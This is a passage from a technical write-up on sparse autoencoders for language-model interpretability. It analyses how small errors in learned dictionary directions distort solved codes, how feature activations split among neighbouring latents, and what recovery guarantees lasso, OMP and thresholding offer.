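| away from a_2 | 1 (1.0) and 2 (0.5) | 0.90, 0.50 | 1.02, 0.68 |

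Solving for the best code on each input almost completely fixes latent 1, the tilted latent. It no longer fires for feature 2, and its activation is within 2% of the right value whenever feature 1 is present. The error has moved to latent 2, whose activations are wrong whenever feature 1 is strong, even though its direction has a cosine of 1 with the true feature.

The same exchange happens in larger dictionaries, at least for small angles and nearly perpendicular directions. With a tied encoder, the added error in latent i comes from its own tilt. After solving, feature j adds about −z_j sinθ_j (u_j·a_i) to latent i, so the error depends on latent j's tilt. A tilted latent for a common feature can therefore cause errors in other latents on many inputs. If feature 1 occurs on 20% of inputs, feature 2 occurs independently on 1%, and d_1 tilts away from a_2, then latent 2 fires on nearly 21%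 of inputs.

A perfect reconstruction can hide errors in the solved code, as in the last two rows of the table. If d_1 is tilted towards a_2 and ε = tanθ, the input lies exactly along d_1, so latent 1 alone rebuilds it perfectly and the best code leaves out feature 2.

Overlap between the features makes the error larger. If they are 30° apart instead of 90°, the same 10° tilt towards a_2 subtracts 0.51 from latent 2's activation instead of 0.18, and a tilt away adds 0.27. In general, if the features are separated by an angle φ, a tilt of θ towards a_2 subtracts sinθ/sin(φ − θ), and a tilt away adds sinθ/sin(φ + θ). When two learned directions are close together, small changes in the input produce large changes in how least squares divides it between them.

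A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't solve the problem. To remove the spurious activation of 0.18 in the perpendicular example, the lasso needs a λ of at least 0.15. But if feature 1 has strength 5, the spurious activation is 0.88, and λ has to be 0.73. A penalty that large also removes every lone feature weaker than 0.73. When the tilt is towards a_2, the penalty increases the error. At λ = 0.1, the solver misses feature 2 if its strength is below 0.26. Limiting OMP to one latent would remove the spurious activation, but then it could never recover both features.

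Herman and Strohmer proved that, under certain conditions, the lasso's error grows at most in proportion to the dictionary error. They used a version that minimises total activation subject to a limit on the reconstruction error. Least squares on the true support, which they treat as the best that any method can do in general, has an error of the same order of magnitude. *Mixed Operators in Compressed Sensing* (Herman and Needell, 2010) extended the analysis to greedy methods, which don't avoid the limit either. *Robustly Stable Signal Recovery in Compressed Sensing with Structured Matrix Perturbation* (2011) adds that no constant multiple of the measurement noise bounds the error, so even noise-free activations give wrong codes if the dictionary is wrong.

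In simulations by Herman and Strohmer, the error in the code was almost exactly proportional to the error in the dictionary. They used random dictionaries of 512 directions in 128 dimensions, with 10 active at a time, and perturbed each dictionary by 1%, 5% and 10%. The average relative errors in the code were 0.0097, 0.049 and 0.097. A random perturbation of 10% tilts each direction by about 6°, so the relative error was roughly tanθ, as in the two-feature example. The proven bound is much looser. For one dictionary whose directions overlap little, with a 5% error, it allows the code to be off by about half its length.

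The theorem also requires a dictionary error below 19%, which corresponds to random tilts of about 11°, or smaller tilts if many directions tilt the same way. The recovery scores reported for trained SAEs usually imply larger angles, so the theorem usually does not apply to them.

### Separating the dictionary from the encoder

Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested whether the encoder or the dictionary limits the performance of SAEs in practice. They generated artificial data with between 50 and 10,000 features, of which at most 10 were active, with strengths drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. They scored each method by the correlation between its codes and the true ones. Because they also knew the true dictionary, they could swap one component at a time.

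FISTA with the true dictionary scored 0.95 or more at every size, so the problem was solvable. In trained SAEs, three ways of getting a code with the same decoder all scored about 0.15 to 0.4: the SAE's encoder, FISTA starting from zero, and FISTA starting from the encoder's output. FISTA's starting point no longer mattered after 100 steps because the lasso has no false minima. Classical dictionary learning, which alternates between solving for the codes with FISTA and updating the dictionary, scored about 0.75 to 0.95 on the same comparison.

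The paper is inconsistent about how much FISTA helps when it uses an SAE's decoder. The main text reports no meaningful improvement, while one part of the appendix describes consistent gains. The choice of λ may partly explain this. With 5,000 features, the best λ raised the score from about 0.25 to 0.4 for some SAEs, still far below the score with the true dictionary.

FISTA could do so little because the SAEs' directions were far from the true ones. With 5,000 features, the cosines between them were only about 0.2 to 0.35, or angles of roughly 70° to 78°. Beyond 60°, the mismatch error from a feature is longer than the feature's own contribution to the activation. The encoders also chose the wrong latents. On inputs with 10 active features, ReLU SAEs activated about 120 latents, of which about one was right. TopK SAEs activated about 10, of which on average fewer than one was right. Refitting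 the strengths of these latents by least squares lowered the scores further.

Classical dictionary learning failed at this scale too. Its average cosine was about 0.25 with 5,000 features, and its score fell to about 0.3 with 10,000. Per-sample inference during training therefore isn't enough to find the right directions. On the smaller problem with 100 features, increasing the training samples from 100 to 1,000 raised classical dictionary learning's score from about 0.5 to 0.98, while ReLU and TopK SAEs levelled off at 0.35 to 0.45 even with 100,000 samples.

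The TopK SAE with 100 features is the exception to the paper's general conclusion, because its weak part was the encoder. Its directions had an average cosine of 0.93 with the true ones (22°), but only about half of the latents it activated were correct. FISTA with the same decoder scored 0.87, even on combinations of features absent from training, so solving for the code recovered most of what the encoder had lost. The paper is inconsistent about whether TopK dictionaries stay this accurate at larger sizes.

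O'Neill and colleagues found a similar pattern on their smaller problem. When the SAE also had to learn its dictionary, re-solving for the codes with that dictionary did about as well as the SAE's own encoder, while full sparse coding scored more than 10% higher. They re-solved with simple gradient steps, so a better solver might have scored higher.

### Comparing pairs of training runs

These experiments suggest that solving for the code helps when the dictionary is nearly right and does little when it is badly wrong. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) report experiments that can be used to test this on a language model. They trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in the random seed, and matched the latents of the two runs by cosine. They then measured the overlap between the latents active in each run, first using the SAEs' encoders and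 then using OMP on the learned dictionaries. The score is the number of latents active in both runs divided by the number active in either.

Like the cosine between two runs' dictionaries, this score doesn't reveal errors that both runs share.

Each SAE had 4,096 latents, with 40 active at a time, and was trained on 768-dimensional activations. The synthetic data had 4,096 true features. Their directions were either independent or clustered, and their strengths could be negative. An ordinary TopK SAE can't represent negative strengths, so Nelson and colleagues also tried AbsTopK, which keeps the 40 readings with the largest absolute values.

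| Data | SAE | Cosine between dictionaries | Agreement, encoder | Agreement, OMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, independent | TopK | 0.606 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Synthetic, independent | AbsTopK | 0.935 | 0.49 | 0.91 |
| Synthetic, clustered | AbsTopK | 0.804 | 0.39 | 0.68 |
| Pythia-160M | TopK | 0.813 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Pythia-160M | AbsTopK | 0.873 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| Pythia-160M | AbsTopK with overlap penalty | 0.858 | 0.53 | 0.47 |

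The rule works on the synthetic data with independent directions. OMP barely helps when the dictionaries disagree badly, but when they agree at 0.935, it raises the number of shared latents from about 26 of the 40 to about 38.

The rule fails on Pythia-160M. The dictionaries of the two TopK runs agree slightly better than those from the clustered synthetic data, yet OMP lowers the agreement between their codes instead of raising it. The AbsTopK dictionaries agree even more closely, but OMP lowers the number of shared latents from about 31 to about 23. Nelson and colleagues saw the same reversal in the vision model DINOv2. The size of the disagreement between dictionaries therefore can't explain why solving for the codes helps on the synthetic data but not on Pythia-160M.

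The Pythia dictionaries may well have more of these shared errors, but that wouldn't explain the result. If two dictionaries were wrong in exactly the same way, OMP would return the same code for both.

Overlap within the dictionary is another possible explanation. For each of the 80 latents with the largest readings on an input, Nelson and colleagues summed its squared cosines with the other 79. The average was 0.18 for the AbsTopK dictionaries on Pythia. Penalizing this sum reduced the average to 0.11 and raised the agreement under OMP from 0.40 to 0.47, even though the dictionaries agreed slightly less. So overlap matters, as the 30° example suggests. They also prove that, in the extreme case, a dictionary can allow two different supports to rebuild every input equally well. But the overlap was even higher, at 0.23, on the clustered synthetic data, where OMP helped a great deal.

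The remaining explanation is that the data differ. Each synthetic activation is an exact sum of 40 features, so it has a correct support, but Pythia's activations may not have one. When Nelson and colleagues replaced the encoder with one that refines its code over five steps, the reconstruction error fell from 0.318 to 0.001 on the independent synthetic data and from 0.319 to 0.040 on the clustered data, but only from 0.179 to 0.148 on Pythia. If no set of 40 latents fits an activation well, many sets may fit it almost equally badly, and a small difference between two dictionaries can then change which set OMP picks. An early change also alters the residual, which affects every later choice. When a direction changes slightly, a one-pass reading also changes only slightly, so two encoders can agree more often without being more accurate. This explanation fits the numbers, but Nelson and colleagues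 didn't test it directly, and they suspect that the remaining instability comes largely from difficulties in training.

Other results on real activations are also mixed. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* tested a design in which each latent connects to only seven input dimensions. The encoder and a simplified OMP chose about 82% of the same latents. OMP improved the relative reconstruction error by only 0.024, which the paper attributes to refitting the strengths. Barin-Pacela and colleagues applied classical dictionary learning with FISTA to Gemma-2-2B and used the codes to classify texts. The average accuracy was 95.8%, compared with 94.6% for a TopK SAE and 95.6% for the raw activations. Their method and the SAE differ in both dictionary and inference, so the comparison doesn't show which of them helped.

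Vafaii and colleagues compared two methods that refine the code on each input but differ in how they refine it and how they learn the dictionary. They trained both on Gemma-2-2B with 524,000 latents and tested how well a single latent could detect a concept. Their own method, BeFOND, reached an accuracy of 0.789. The other reached 0.751, below the 0.774 of a one-pass SAE trained on the same amount of data.

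## When is one feature's activation divided among neighbouring latents?

A tilted direction usually causes more error in a solved code when the features are closer together. If two latents lie near one feature, a small disturbance in the input can determine how the feature's activation is divided between them.

### The same tilt between closer features

Suppose the true directions of features 1 and 2 are separated by an angle φ. The learned direction d_2 is exact, but d_1 is tilted by θ from the true direction a_1, within the plane of the two features. Only feature 1 is active, at strength 1, so the solver has to find activations f_1 and f_2 such that f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 = a_1.

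If d_1 tilts away from a_2, the learned directions are φ + θ apart and a_1 lies between them. To find f_2, consider only the components at right angles to d_1. Latent 1 contributes nothing there, a_1 has a component of sinθ, and d_2 has one of sin(φ + θ). Latent 2 must therefore supply all of the sinθ. The components at right angles to d_2 give f_1 in the same way:

f_1 = sinφ / sin(φ + θ), f_2 = sinθ / sin(φ + θ).

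If d_1 tilts towards a_2, the learned directions are only φ − θ apart, and a_1 lies outside them. The same steps give

f_1 = sinφ / sin(φ − θ), f_2 = −sinθ / sin(φ − θ).

For a tilt of 10°, the values are:

| Angle φ (cosine) | Tilt away: latents 1, 2 | Tilt towards: latents 1, 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 90° (0) | 1.015, 0.176 | 1.015, −0.176 |
| 60° (0.50) | 0.922, 0.185 | 1.131, −0.227 |
| 30° (0.87) | 0.778, 0.270 | 1.462, −0.508 |
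| 20° (0.94) | 0.684, 0.347 | 1.970, −1.000 |

As before, a positive value for latent 2 is a spurious activation. If the value is negative, feature 2 registers only when its strength exceeds the value's magnitude. At 20°, feature 2 must be stronger than feature 1 to register.

The sum of the two activations is much more reliable than the division between them. At 30°, the sum is 1.05 for a tilt away and 0.95 for a tilt towards, both within 5% of the true strength.

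A tilt out of the plane of the two features causes less false activation. If d_1 tilts by 10° at right angles to both features, latent 2's false activation is zero when the features are perpendicular, 0.02 when they are 60° apart and 0.10 when they are 30° apart. A random tilt in a high-dimensional space lies almost entirely outside the plane of any given pair, so the table applies mainly to tilts towards or away from a particular neighbour.

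### Larger sets of active latents

With more latents active, the error in the code is still D_S⁺(A_S − D_S)z. Its length is at most the length of the mismatch error, (A_S − D_S)z, divided by σ_min, the smallest singular value of D_S. This singular value is the length of the shortest vector that the active directions can produce from a code of length 1.

For two directions separated by an acute angle ψ, a code change of length 1 produces the shortest vector when it raises one latent and lowers the other by the same amount, because the two contributions partly cancel. The length of that vector is σ_min = √(1 − cosψ), which is 1 at 90° but only 0.25 at 20°. At 20°, correcting a small mismatch along the difference between the two directions therefore requires a code change four times as long as the mismatch. In the 30° example, the tilt towards a_2 leaves the learned directions 20° apart and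 creates a mismatch of length 0.17. The bound therefore allows a code error of up to 0.71, and the actual error is 0.69.

A set of latents can be badly conditioned even if no two of them are close. The three directions at 120° whose equal activations cancel, for example, have a σ_min of zero. For this reason, the classical theory of sparse recovery puts a condition on whole sets. The restricted isometry property requires that

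(1 − δ)‖f‖² ≤ ‖D_S f‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖f‖²

for every code f on every set S of a given size. It keeps σ_min at or above √(1 − δ). Nobody can check every set of 40 latents in a dictionary of 4,096, so Nelson and colleagues define an approximate version. It applies only to sets that occur in the data, namely the latents active on either of two independently drawn inputs.

They prove that if two SAEs both satisfy this condition and reconstruct the data almost perfectly, their directions and codes nearly agree, up to order and sign. The theorem also assumes enough variety in which latents fire together and how strongly. (They strengthened one of these assumptions after a computer formalisation exposed a gap in the original proof.)

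With 40 active latents, the theorem, as formally stated, requires reconstruction errors below 1% of the largest activation's length, whatever the value of δ. Nelson and colleagues scaled their activations to length 1, and their reported mean squared errors for Pythia-160M correspond to typical errors of about 40%, so the theorem gives no guarantee for those SAEs.

Their measure of overlap sums each latent's squared cosines with the other 79 of the 80 latents with the largest readings, then averages the sums. This average can also be low when one pair of latents is nearly parallel. Suppose all 80 directions are perpendicular except for two with a cosine of 0.98. The average is only 0.024, far below the 0.18 they measured on Pythia, because most of the latents are well separated. Yet σ_min is 0.14, and the pair may divide its activation unreliably.

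### Different codes from the same directions

Even if every training run produces the same dictionary, that dictionary may not determine the codes. Nelson and colleagues state in Theorem 3.2 that, for some dictionaries, every continuous encoder that uses at most k latents per input and whose codes use all the directions has an alternative that reconstructs equally well. The alternative is also continuous and has the same limit, but it activates different latents on some inputs.

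The proof constructs such a dictionary by starting with k perpendicular directions and adding two more in the plane of the last two. Either pair can produce every vector in that plane, so an encoder can switch pairs without changing the reconstruction. For example, the outer pair could lie at 0° and 90° and the inner pair at 27° and 63°. An input of length 1 at 45° can then be reconstructed exactly with two latents, using either the outer pair with activations of 0.71 each or the inner pair with activations of 0.53 each.

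The theorem allows negative activations. If activations must be non-negative, both pairs can represent an input in this plane only when it lies between the inner directions. A penalty on total activation would then select the inner pair, whose activations total 1.05 compared with 1.41 for the outer pair, but a limit on the number of active latents would not distinguish the pairs because both have two. The theorem shows that stable directions don't guarantee stable codes, but it doesn't show that trained dictionaries contain this arrangement.

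### Two latents around one feature

Suppose that the dictionary has two latents for one feature a, with directions tilted by θ to opposite sides:

d_+ = cosθ a + sinθ u, d_− = cosθ a − sinθ u.

Consider an input of length 1 at an angle α from the feature, on the side of d_+. Let s be the sum of the two activations and t the difference, f_+ − f_−. The lasso then minimises

½(cosα − s cosθ)² + ½(sinα − t sinθ)² + λs.

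The penalty affects only the sum, so s and t can be found separately:

s = cosα/cosθ − λ/cos²θ, t = sinα/sinθ.

When the input lies exactly along the feature, α and t are zero, so the latents share the activation equally. With θ = 10° and λ = 0.1, each has an activation of 0.46, whereas a single latent aligned exactly with the feature would have 0.90.

The second latent drops out when t reaches s, because its activation can't go below zero. Multiplying t ≥ s by sinθ cosθ and rearranging gives

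sin(θ − α) ≤ λ tanθ.

The left side is the sine of the angle between the input and d_+. In the example, the d_+ latent is active alone only when this angle is at most 1.0°. The same limit applies near the other latent, so both are active across about 18 of the 20 degrees between them. For an input of strength r, λ/r replaces λ, so the range where both are active widens as r increases.

For an input along the feature itself, the lasso activates both latents when λ < cosθ and neither when λ ≥ cosθ, so raising the penalty never leaves just one active. It uses both because together they can reconstruct the feature exactly with a total activation of 1.015, while one alone leaves an error of 0.17. If the latents' directions are identical, the objective depends only on the sum of their activations, so every division is equally good.

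Other methods divide the activation differently. The table gives the activations of the two latents, again with θ = 10°. In the rows marked with an asterisk, the two latents tie when the input lies along the feature, and either could come first.

| Method | Input along the feature | Input 3° towards d_+ |
|---|---|---|
| Tied encoder, both kept | 0.98, 0.98 | 0.99, 0.97 |
| Top-1, or OMP with one latent* | 0.98, 0 | 0.99, 0 |
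| Lasso, λ = 0.1 | 0.46, 0.46 | 0.61, 0.30 |
| OMP with two latents | 0.51, 0.51 | 0.66, 0.36 |
| Plain matching pursuit, two steps* | 0.98, 0.06 | 0.99, 0.04 |

A tied encoder that keeps both latents reconstructs the feature at nearly twice its strength. Top-1 selection assigns the whole activation to one latent, depending on the sign of the input's component along u. Interference from other features can flip that sign from one input to the next, so each latent activates on only some of the feature's inputs and looks like a detector for that subset.

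OMP also starts with one latent. The other then has an inner product of only 0.06 with the residual, so OMP picks most other active features before it. If OMP has enough picks left to add the second latent, refitting divides the activation between the two. In plain matching pursuit, most of the activation stays with the latent picked first.

The lasso and two-latent OMP are also sensitive to small disturbances. A sideways component of only 0.05 is enough to produce the 3° shift in the last column, which changes the lasso's division from 1:1 to 2:1.

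### Missed activations and misleading ablations

Sharing can hide a feature that is clearly present. Suppose a researcher counts a latent as active above 0.3. A single exact latent would pass this threshold once the feature's strength exceeded 0.3, but two latents sharing the feature equally through least squares would pass it only above a strength of about 0.59. Between those strengths, neither of the two latents counts as active, although their activations add up to roughly the feature's strength.

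The same can happen inside a one-pass SAE. Shrinking the readings of two latents that fire together can lower the training loss, since at full size they would reconstruct the feature twice. Once each reading is about half the feature's strength, a JumpReLU threshold can remove both. TopK can drop two readings of 0.5 and keep a reading of 0.6 from a weaker feature. If only one of the two readings survives, the reconstruction contains half of the feature.

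Ablation experiments set a latent's activation to zero and measure how the model's output changes. If two latents share a feature, with activations of 0.51 each, ablating one removes half of the feature. If the output depends linearly on the feature, the experiment then measures only half of the feature's effect. An output that depends on whether the feature exceeds a threshold might not change.

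When only one of the two latents is active on each input, ablating one removes the feature completely on some inputs and has no effect on the rest. Deleting a latent from the dictionary and solving again can be even more misleading, because the other latent then activates at 0.98 in its place. Ablating both latents together removes the whole feature.

Comparing latents by their ablation effects doesn't reliably identify the fragments of a feature either. Suvorikova and colleagues show that when the output depends linearly on the activation, the similarity between two latents' effects is the product of a measure of how much the latents fire together and the cosine between the output changes their directions cause. Two latents with identical directions that never fire together therefore have a similarity of zero.

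In their model, splitting has a similar effect on comparisons between SAEs. If one SAE has a single latent for a feature and another divides the same activation among latents that fire one at a time, the activation similarity between the single latent and a fragment is the square root of the fragment's share of the squared activation. That is 0.71 for two equal fragments and 0.32 for ten. If the fragments instead share every activation in fixed proportions, each has a similarity of 1. A search for matching latents could therefore miss the fragments in the first case and find all of them in the second.

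### Near-duplicates in trained dictionaries

A tilted latent can lead to a near-duplicate. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) studies the best solutions to dictionary learning with a lasso penalty of weight λ. An extra latent can lower the loss whenever some input's residual is longer than λ. When a feature is active at strength 1, a single latent with the exact direction leaves a residual of length λ because the penalty shrinks its activation. If the latent is tilted by an angle θ, the residual's length is √(λ² + sin²θ), or 0.20 for a 10° tilt with λ = 0.1. Any tilt therefore allows a second latent to lower the loss, although training could also remove the excess residual by rotating the first latent.

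To look for near-duplicates, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, measured each latent's cosine with its nearest neighbour. In the Gemma Scope SAEs they examined, the cosines were higher than for random directions, but few were extremely high. Some SAEs had between 10 and 100 latents with a neighbour above 0.97, or within 14°. In one SAE with 262,000 latents, they found that every such neighbour was dead, meaning that it never fired in over 250 million tokens. A dead neighbour takes no activation, so a high cosine alone doesn't prove that a feature's activation is divided.

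In an SAE for the vision model Inception-v1, trained with a penalty on total activation, a larger share of latents had very close neighbours than in the Gemma Scope SAEs. Michaud and colleagues suggest that these may be duplicates, which such a penalty hardly discourages. That fits the lasso calculation, where two latents 20° apart needed only 1.5% more total activation than a single exact latent. The Gemma Scope SAEs use JumpReLU and a penalty on the number of active latents, so dividing a feature's activation among latents increases their penalty more. But the models differ too, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the penalty.

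*C²R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty to discourage divided features. For each latent, it takes the neighbour with the most similar decoder direction and multiplies the squared cosine between the two directions by the sum of the two latents' activation norms. Each norm is the square root of the latent's summed squared activations over a batch of inputs. If one latent represents a feature of strength 1 on N inputs, the sum of norms is √N. If two latents each activate at full strength on a different half of the inputs, the sum rises to 1.41√N. If they instead split every activation equally, the sum remains √N, so only the cosine factor discourages that kind of sharing.

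On Gemma-2-2B, a 65,536-latent SAE trained with the penalty showed less splitting than an ordinary BatchTopK SAE, by Jin and colleagues' measure, and its reconstruction was no worse. They caution that the penalty may also suppress distinct features whose directions are moderately similar. A lower splitting score therefore doesn't show whether the SAE lost duplicate latents or distinct features.

### Subtypes and curved features

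When researchers train a larger SAE, one latent can be replaced by several more specific ones, which is called feature splitting. For example, a latent for base64 text (data encoded as ordinary characters) may be replaced by separate latents for its digits and letters. The new latents may track real subtypes, but the training objective can also cause splitting when there are no subtypes. Shi and colleagues describe a test by Makelov and colleagues on data drawn from two round clusters in 100 dimensions. Over a wide range of penalty weights, a random dictionary of 1,000 latents had a lower combined reconstruction error and sparsity penalty than the best dictionary of two latents.

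Dorrell gives a general reason for splitting. If an input activates two latents with different directions, a single latent pointing in the input's direction could fit it equally well with less total activation. With enough latents, an optimal dictionary can therefore keep splitting until each direction in which inputs lie has its own latent. So continued splitting as an SAE grows isn't evidence that the model uses finer and finer concepts.

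A dictionary can also divide a general feature among latents for real subtypes. Suppose the model has one direction for "dog" and further directions for breeds, which are active only when "dog" is. Dorrell proves that an optimal dictionary can't have separate latents where one is active only when the other is, unless their directions coincide. It instead has latents that are never active together, such as one per breed, each including the "dog" direction, so no single latent is active on every dog. In feature absorption, a related outcome, a general latent survives but stays off for some subtypes.

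We can't distinguish this case from angular error using only the angles between decoder directions. Suppose "dog" has strength 1, each breed adds a component of strength 0.2, and all these directions are perpendicular. The latents for two breeds are then about 16° apart, which is also the angle between two latents for a single feature that are each off by 8° in opposite directions.

Activations give better evidence. If the split comes from angular error, the division between the latents depends on the input's component along u, which varies with the other active features. If the latents track breeds, the division should follow the breed on new inputs. By this standard, one case in GPT-2 small looks artificial. Shi and colleagues report that at least ten latents divided a two-valued attribute, the position of a name in a sentence. These latents fired on small, mostly separate sets of prompts,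 and the sets had no evident meaning. But the model may still use a distinction that isn't obvious, and Shi and colleagues found no study that tested whether the latents have distinct effects.

Such a test could move activation from one latent to the other while keeping their sum fixed, which changes the model's activation only along the difference between the two directions. The model uses the distinction if the output shifts from one breed to another, but one latent would have been enough if the output stays the same. An unrelated change is harder to interpret, because angular error may have tilted one of the latents towards another feature.

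Latents can also divide a feature because it is curved. For example, the days of the week lie on a circle, and each latent covers only part of it. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026), SAEs trained on Llama-3.1-8B had latents that responded to particular days, or to particular decades and final digits of years, and their responses rose and fell smoothly and overlapped. Reconstructions of such features kept improving even when they used many more latents than the curves have dimensions, so the SAEs had spread each curve over a large, partly redundant group of latents.

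Smooth, ordered responses suggest a curved feature rather than random tilts, but interventions provide stronger evidence. When Bhalla and colleagues gradually moved the model's activation from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday, the probabilities of the related outputs also changed smoothly. The positions between the latents therefore affected the model's outputs.

Curvature doesn't always lead to this kind of division. Michaud and colleagues found that SAEs could use dozens of latents to cover an artificial circle of fixed radius. When the radius also varied, the SAEs stopped improving at about two latents per dimension, which is enough for a positive and a negative direction along each axis.

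The latents that cover a curve needn't have similar directions, so a search for near-duplicates can miss them. Bhalla and colleagues took three latents each for colours, days and temperature and tried five ways of grouping them. Decoder cosine similarity failed to recover the groups. Conditional co-activation worked well, as did a statistical model that estimates how strongly each pair of latents encourages or suppresses each other's firing. Strong suppression can mean that two latents cover different parts of a curve, but near-duplicates that fire on different inputs also suppress each other.

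Retraining also doesn't settle whether latents divide a feature arbitrarily or reflect a real curve, because the latents can change between runs in both cases. Bhalla and colleagues point out that a curved feature allows many equally good arrangements of latents, so different runs can produce different ones.

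## How many features can be active before a given angle causes errors?

Most examples so far had one or two active features. An input to a language model may have dozens, and each can interfere with every latent. The angle an SAE can tolerate therefore depends on the number of active features, k, and on how much their strengths differ. It also depends on whether the code must be right on every possible input or only on typical ones.

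### The worst case for a one-pass encoder

This analysis assumes a tied encoder with a threshold, and that all strengths lie between z_min and z_max. Latent i's reading is its signal, z_i cosθ, plus interference of z_j (d_i·a_j) from every other active feature j. The overlap d_i·a_j differs from a_i·a_j by at most δ = 2 sin(θ/2), the distance between d_i and a_i. If the coherence is μ, each other active feature adds at most z_max(μ + δ) of interference.

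If latent i's feature is present, k − 1 other features interfere with it, so its reading is at least

z_min cosθ − (k − 1) z_max (μ + δ).

If its feature is absent, all k active features interfere, and the reading is at most k z_max (μ + δ). A single threshold can separate present from absent features on every input if the lower limit exceeds the upper one:

z_min cosθ > (2k − 1) z_max (μ + δ).

The table gives the largest angle that satisfies this condition when μ = 0.05, for different ratios between the strongest and weakest features.

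| Active features, k | Ratio 1 | Ratio 2 | Ratio 5 | Ratio 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41° | 24° | 8.5° | 2.9° |
| 2 | 16° | 6.6° | 1.0° | none |
| 3 | 8.5° | 2.9° | none | none |
| 5 | 3.5° | 0.3° | none | none |
| 10 | 0.15° | none | none | none |
| 11 | none | none | none | none |

With 11 active features, even exact directions fail the test, because the overlaps between features alone exceed the margin (21 × 0.05 = 1.05, which is more than 1).

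The ratio of strengths multiplies 2k − 1, so doubling the ratio has about the same effect as doubling the number of active features. The ratio matters even when features appear one at a time. If a feature of strength 20 overlaps another by 0.05, the other's latent reads 1, just as it would if its own feature were present with strength 1. A TopK encoder with the correct k avoids part of this problem because it only has to rank the readings within each input. The same inequality then applies, with z_min and z_max as the strengths of the weakest and strongest features on that input.

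Realistic dictionaries can't meet this condition. *SynthSAEBench* has an average of 34 active features, which would require a coherence below 1/67, or about 0.015. The Welch bound for its 16,384 features in 768 dimensions is 0.035, so no arrangement of that many directions could meet the condition, even with no angular error. A dictionary with coherence at the Welch bound would meet it only with 14 or fewer active features.

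The inequality also overestimates the effect of the tilt. It allows a direction to lean by the full δ towards every active feature at once, which is impossible when those features are nearly perpendicular. A tilt of δ shared equally among five perpendicular features has a component of only δ/√5 along each, so their total contribution is √5 δ instead of 5δ. Correcting for this raises the allowed angle from 3.5° to 6.7° for five active features of equal strength, and from 0.15° to 0.4° for ten. The correction doesn't help with 11, because the limit there doesn't come from the tilt.

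### What randomness adds

Interference rarely adds up to the worst case. Arora and colleagues prove a probabilistic version for the same encoder, with the threshold at C/2, where C is the smallest strength an active feature can have. With very high probability, the latents that pass the threshold are exactly those whose features are present, and their signs are correct (Lemma 10).

The lemma expresses the coherence μ as μ₀/√m, where m is the dimension. It allows δ to be up to a small constant divided by log m, and the number of active features k to be up to about √m/(μ₀ log m). In terms of μ, the limit on k is of order 1/(μ log m), which is no better than the worst-case limit of about 1/(2μ). The lemma does improve the limit on the angle, because the allowed δ depends only on the dimension as long as k stays within its limit. In the worst case, δ must stay below about 1/(2k), which shrinks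 with every additional active feature.

Most of this gain comes from the signs of the strengths. Arora and colleagues assume the strengths are independent and average zero, so a feature's contribution is as likely to be negative as positive. The total interference is then typically the square root of the sum of the squared overlaps, which is much smaller than the sum of their absolute values. Low coherence means the active features are nearly perpendicular, so the tilt adds at most 2δ to that square root, however many features are active.

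The assumptions about feature strengths matter too. Strengths must be sub-Gaussian, meaning very large values are rare, so one feature seldom dominates the interference. The minimum strength C leaves a gap for the threshold. In the proof, interference stays below C/4, so latents for absent features are below C/4 and latents for present features are at least about 3C/4. The logarithms appear because the interference bound must hold for all latents at once. Arora and colleagues remark that when strengths vary little, sparse recovery is much easier and doesn't need an iterative solver.

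The limit on k, the number of active features, is higher when the active features are chosen at random. According to the paper's main text, thresholding fails above √m/(μ₀ log m) active features, but a lemma in the appendix raises this limit to order m/log m if every set of k features is equally likely.

The lemmas leave their constants unspecified, so they don't give an angle for any particular SAE. For a rough estimate, suppose a dictionary has 16,384 random directions, every active feature has strength 1, and the threshold is 0.5. For all latents to be right at once on 99% of inputs, typical interference must be at most about a fifth of the threshold. Typical interference is √(k/m), so this allows about one active feature per hundred dimensions, or seven in 768 dimensions. The closest pair of directions in such a dictionary has a cosine of about 0.2, so the worst-case condition would allow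 only two active features.

As before, a random tilt of 10° hardly changes this estimate, but a tilt towards an active feature makes a false activation much more likely.

The assumption about signs is a poor fit for most SAEs, whose activations can't be negative. If the model's own feature strengths are also non-negative, they can't average zero, so any cancellation has to come from a mix of positive and negative overlaps between directions. Random directions have this mix, unlike directions that all point partly the same way.

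### Guarantees for the lasso

Thresholding is easy to analyse because each reading has a simple formula, which the lasso's code lacks. Arora and colleagues say they chose thresholding partly because methods like the lasso are hard to analyse with an inexact dictionary.

*On the Sample Complexity of Predictive Sparse Coding* (Mehta and Gray, 2012) proves two theorems about how far the lasso's code moves when its dictionary changes. At the lasso's solution, the direction of every active latent has an inner product of size λ with the residual, and the inner products for inactive latents are no larger than λ in size. The margin, τ, is how far below λ the inactive latents' inner products stay. If τ is small, an inactive latent is close to switching on.

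The sparse coding stability theorem applies to inputs of length at most 1. Suppose that all but s latents have a margin of more than τ, and that the two dictionaries differ by at most ε in spectral norm, where

ε ≤ τ²λ/43.

Then the latents with this margin stay off under the second dictionary, and the distance between the two codes is at most

3ε√s/(λμ_s).

Here μ_s is a lower bound on the squared smallest singular value of any set of s directions in either dictionary. Larger values of μ_s are better, unlike with the coherence μ. The spectral norm of the difference between the dictionaries is at least the distance between any two matched directions, so the theorem limits every latent's angle.

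With λ = 0.1 and τ = 0.05, the largest allowed ε is 0.0000058, so no direction may be off by more than about 0.0003°. Within this limit, with s = 34 and μ_s = 0.5, the codes are guaranteed to differ by at most 0.002. But if all 16,384 directions in a 768-dimensional dictionary were randomly tilted by 10°, the spectral norm of the difference between the original and tilted dictionaries would be about 1, or 170,000 times the limit.

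The example with two perpendicular features shows how conservative the theorem's limit on tilt is. When only feature 1 is active, at strength 1, and λ = 0.1, the residual lies along a_1, so its inner product with latent 2's direction is zero. The margin is therefore as large as it can be, almost 0.1, and the theorem's limit is 0.0013°. Solving the lasso directly shows that latent 2 stays off until d_1 tilts 6.4° away from a_2, nearly 5,000 times the theorem's limit.

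Mehta and Gray's other theorem guarantees that the same latents are active under both dictionaries. It requires every inactive latent to have the margin τ and every active latent to have an activation above τ. In return, the allowed perturbation grows in proportion to τ instead of τ²:

ε ≤ τμ_s / ((s + μ_s)/λ + √s + μ_s).

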